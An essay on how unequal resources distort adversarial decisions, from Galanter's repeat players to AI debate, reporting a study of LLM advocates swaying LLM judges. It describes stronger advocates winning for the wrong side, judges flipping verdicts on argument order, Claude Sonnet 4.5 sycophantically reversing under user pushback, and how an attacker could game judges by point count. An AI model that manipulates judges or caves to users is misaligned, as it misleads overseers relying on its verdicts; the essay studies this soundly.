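In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", who seldom go to court, from "repeat players", who fight many similar cases and can withstand losing any one of them. Someone injured in a car crash is a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. Most repeat players are also richer, but a wealthy person on trial for a crime is still a one-shotter. Galanter presented this as conjecture drawn from scattered research.

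A repeat player can draft the contract before any dispute arises, keep the records it will need, and spread the cost of specialist lawyers over hundreds of cases. Its staff also get to know the court's staff. Galanter quotes an observer of small claims courts who noticed that a clerk was more willing to believe creditors than debtors because the clerk knew the creditors.

Repeat players can also choose which disputes reach a judge, and the rulings in those disputes can shape the law for later ones. When American car dealers sued manufacturers under a law requiring good faith, a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. It offered settlements when the facts favoured the dealer, and the dealers accepted because they wanted money rather than precedents. It fought the other cases, so the courts interpreted the law mostly in cases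 where the dealer looked bad.

Even if every one of those rulings was correct on its facts, the resulting rule could still have favoured the manufacturers. The same could happen in debate if a developer trained the judge on past verdicts and one party had chosen most of the disputes.

### What win rates leave out

Galanter cites an analysis of 7,900 civil cases in three cities. Businesses and government bodies brought almost six in ten of them, and they won more often than individual plaintiffs and settled and lost less often. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* describes a similar ranking in later research, where governments generally did better than businesses, and businesses did better than individuals. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* calls this one of the most consistent findings in the study of law and society, although the advantage can shrink in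 limited circumstances.

Richer parties may bring and settle different cases than poorer parties do, so a high win rate doesn't show that money sways judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces 100 claims and 60 of them are justified. If all 100 went before a judge who never made mistakes, the company would win 40%. If it settled the 50 strongest claims and fought the rest, the same judge would hear 40 unjustified claims and 10 justified ones, and the company would win 80%.

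Settlement can also hide a richer party's advantage. A poorer party who expects to be outspent may accept a low offer or drop the claim, so the effect of the money never shows up in a verdict. Galanter suggests that the most successful repeat players may be the ones whose opponents give up.

These effects are hard to separate in figures for the US Supreme Court. The side that appealed won about two thirds of the time, and the federal government won about 70% of its own appeals. But when the other side appealed, the government won 56% of the time (in 1964 to 1966), although a party defending an appeal normally won only about a third. The government's lawyers appealed only one in ten of the defeats they could have taken to the Supreme Court, while their opponents appealed nearly half. The opponents' appeals therefore probably included more weak ones, which would explain part of the government's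 success. According to the research that Galanter cites, the government also won because its lawyers were skilled, they had earned the justices' trust, and its position often matched the court's own views.

Researchers can compare cases of the same type, but they can't see how strong each case looked to the lawyers who decided whether to settle it. Assigning lawyers by lottery after the cases are filed would solve this, because the cases with and without an assigned lawyer would be equally strong on average. Any large difference in results would then have to come from the legal help.

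### When rivals bring out the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between parties trying to persuade a judge brings out all the relevant information. According to Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) in *Sequential Advocacy*, the parties in this model can conceal facts but not falsify them.

A sophisticated judge may not need competition between the parties. Suppose a manufacturer has tested a product, which scored somewhere from 1 to 10, and the judge assumes the worst if the manufacturer stays silent. A manufacturer with a 10 will publish it. Silence then implies a score of 9 at most, so a manufacturer with a 9 will publish too, and so on down the scale until only a manufacturer with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing.

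An unsophisticated judge draws no conclusion from silence and learns only what somebody reveals. An opponent helps such a judge, because a fact that damages one side is useful to the other. Debate with a weak judge depends on a result from Milgrom and Roberts, who found that when the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for scepticism and prior knowledge.

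But the opponent has to have the damaging fact. If only the manufacturer has the test results, the judge must again draw conclusions from silence, and those conclusions are much weaker when the judge doesn't know whether a test took place. Imagine 100 manufacturers, half of them with harmful products. Half of each group have run a test that always gives the right answer, and they publish only good results. All 50 with harmful products stay silent, as do the 25 with safe products and no test. A rational judge can conclude only that a silent manufacturer's product is harmful with a probability of two thirds, whereas silence would prove harm if the judge knew that every manufacturer had run the test.

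A rich party can therefore gain by commissioning research privately and withholding unfavorable results. The model assumes that evidence cannot be falsified, so a party that can afford to produce misleading evidence does better still.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have their information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask how to get people to look for it. In the version that Beniers and colleagues set out, a decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. Evidence for A and evidence for B cancel out, so the status quo remains, as it would if nobody had found anything. The decision-maker can reward people based on the decision but not on the quality of their evidence.

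Let x be the chance that a search for one side's evidence succeeds, K the cost of each search, and w the reward for any decision that changes the status quo. An investigator who searches for only one side's evidence gains xw − K on average. One who searches for both sides' evidence gains 2x(1 − x)w − 2K, because the reward comes only if exactly one search succeeds. When x is one half, the chance of a reward is the same either way, so the second search adds a cost of K without raising the expected reward, however large w is.

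The decision-maker can instead give the work to two advocates and pay each only when the decision goes their way. If both search, each gains x(1 − x)w − K on average, where w is the reward and K is the cost of searching. When x is one half, a reward of 4K is just enough to cover each advocate's cost on average, and the decision-maker gets both searches.

Debate training also rewards debaters according to the verdict, and the developer can set those rewards, so in this respect it fits the model better than a lawsuit does. Beniers and colleagues add that when the two sides take turns, B's advocate can at best restore the status quo once A's advocate has found something, and will search only if that result is also rewarded.

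The argument fails when one side can't afford K. Suppose good evidence exists for each side 60% of the time, and a search finds it five times in six when it exists, so that x is again one half. A's advocate produces evidence and B's produces none. The chance that B has good evidence nobody found is 20% if B searched and 60% if B didn't, but the judge hears the same thing either way. A judge who knew that B couldn't afford to search would have reason to be less confident, but still wouldn't know what B would have found.

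Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, modelled two adversaries who pay for public information to influence a decision. When information becomes more expensive for one of them, that one collects less and the other collects more, which can also widen the inequality between them. Laboratory participants behaved much as the model predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time. Neither adversary in the model can hide what they find, so a disclosure rule alone wouldn't correct this.

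### AI judges and skilled advocates

Software can easily argue the same case many times with the lawyers swapped, which courts can't do. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of University College Dublin used 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In every case, at least one of the real judges had dissented, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

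Four AI advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case, with instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts. The experimenters drew one argument for each side at random, always from different advocates, and showed the pair to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Each advocate was equally likely to get either side, so if the quality of argument made no difference, each would win about half the time.

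The stronger advocate won more often before every judge, with average win rates across all pairs of advocates ranging from 58% to about 70%, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to just over 90%.

The averages somewhat overstate the effect because, for each judge and each pair, the calculation counts whichever advocate won more often as the stronger one. With about 100 trials per pair, even a judge who decided by coin toss would appear to favour the "stronger" advocate about 54% of the time. All the effects were still statistically significant.

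If each case has a right answer, the win rates also imply a minimum for E, the rate at which the wrong side wins. An advocate that wins 90% of 200 trials, arguing for the right side in half of them, has 180 wins. At most 100 of those can come from arguing for the right side, so at least 80 must come from the 100 trials in which it argues for the wrong side. E is therefore at least 80% when the better advocate is on the wrong side. The result was roughly this with DeepSeek's chat model as judge. When Gemini 3 Pro judged with its larger reasoning budget, the stronger advocate won about 67% of the time, so E was at least about a third.

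These error rates are very high for a difference in skill alone, since both advocates had the same facts and word limit. But the cases were chosen because judges had disagreed about them. Some may have no single right answer, so deciding them differently may not be an error. The advocates should also matter less on easier questions.

A low score in this experiment doesn't always mean that a judge resists manipulation. GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, had the lowest average of all. In a follow-up test, it changed 58% of its verdicts when the same two arguments appeared in the opposite order, and 82% when it was given only an argument against its original verdict. It seems to have favoured the better advocate less than the other judges did because it could hardly tell the arguments apart. Gemini's average was also fairly low, but its newer version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed only 11% of its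 verdicts when the order changed and about 10% when it was given only one side. It was probably relying on its own assessment of the case.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched verdicts in 11% to 18% of trials when it only read a one-sided argument, but in 55% to 66% when a user made the argument in reply to its verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A judge hearing two opposing advocates has no single user to agree with.

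### Better arguments or better packaging

An advocate who notices a relevant precedent that the other side missed helps the court, while one who wins by making the same points sound more impressive may be manipulating it. In cases with no agreed answer, win rates alone can't distinguish the two, because nobody can check whether an advocate's method works as well for wrong answers as for right ones.

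Suttle and Lillis looked for indirect signs. They gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which should have helped the weaker advocates most if they had been losing for lack of good points. With the summary, the advocates' influence fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. The judges also tended to be more easily swayed in American cases than in Irish ones. AI models can probably draw on more American law than Irish law, so the stronger advocates may have had more to say in the American cases. This difference suggests that legal content played some part, but the variation between countries was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons.

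Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The AI judges may have been responding to something the graduates didn't value, but the graduates agreed with each other too little to be a good standard for evaluating the AI judges.

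All four Qwen judges favoured whichever advocate made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. An attacker who knew which model was judging could adjust the number of points without changing the substance of the case. A clearer test would use questions of settled law and measure whether extra skill helps the right side more than the wrong one.

### What courts do about unequal parties

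Disclosure duties directly address concealment. *Mutual Persuasion* gives the example of the Brady rule, named after a 1963 Supreme Court case, which requires American prosecutors to give the defence any material evidence that points towards innocence. The evidence then reaches the party with a motive to use it, as Milgrom and Roberts's result requires. The rule only works if prosecutors comply, though, and a defendant may not know what to ask for. The organisers of a debate can give both sides the same documents, but they can't share evidence that an outside attacker has never admitted to having.

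Cross-examination is another way to expose something hidden. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a party who questions an opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld evidence. They find that without suitable safeguards, this questioning makes the court's decisions worse. Debate protocols that reward a debater for casting doubt on an honest opponent may need similar safeguards.

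Page limits stop a rich party from overwhelming the other side with paperwork, but they don't equalise skill. The AI advocates all had the same 300-word limit, and the best still beat the worst up to nine times in ten. Similarly, in the earlier persuasion experiments, limits on speed and length brought an AI down only to the level of coached champion debaters.

An appeal gives the losing side a second judge, provided it can pay for one. A repeat player can choose which cases to appeal based on the rule they will produce, as the car manufacturers did. With AI judges, a second hearing costs very little. An operator could run every case again with the arguments in the opposite order and send those whose verdict changed to a person. In the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, this would have flagged between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. It wouldn't catch a wrong verdict that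 a skilled advocate could win whether they argued first or second.

Funding a lawyer for the poorer side raises h, the honest side's resources, when the poorer side is in the right. A legal aid office that handles thousands of evictions is itself a repeat player, so its clients gain some of the advantages Galanter described. Funding should also help by making evidence cheaper for the poorer side, which in the model by Brocas and colleagues leads that side to collect more and its opponent to collect less. But clients still differ in how well they use a lawyer. Galanter cites research on injury claims that found better results for clients who pressed their lawyers, gathered information and sought second opinions. These clients were disproportionately of higher social status.

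Giving the weaker side better material is cheaper than giving it a better advocate, but probably much less effective. When GPT-4o argued against itself, the copy that had seen the real lawyers' arguments won 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the judge. When GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had both seen them, GPT-5.1 kept most of its lead, and with DeepSeek's chat model as judge it still won about 90% of the time. A developer who runs both debaters can give each side the same model, but a company judging a contractor's claims would have to find and pay for an opponent as capable as the contractor's advocate.
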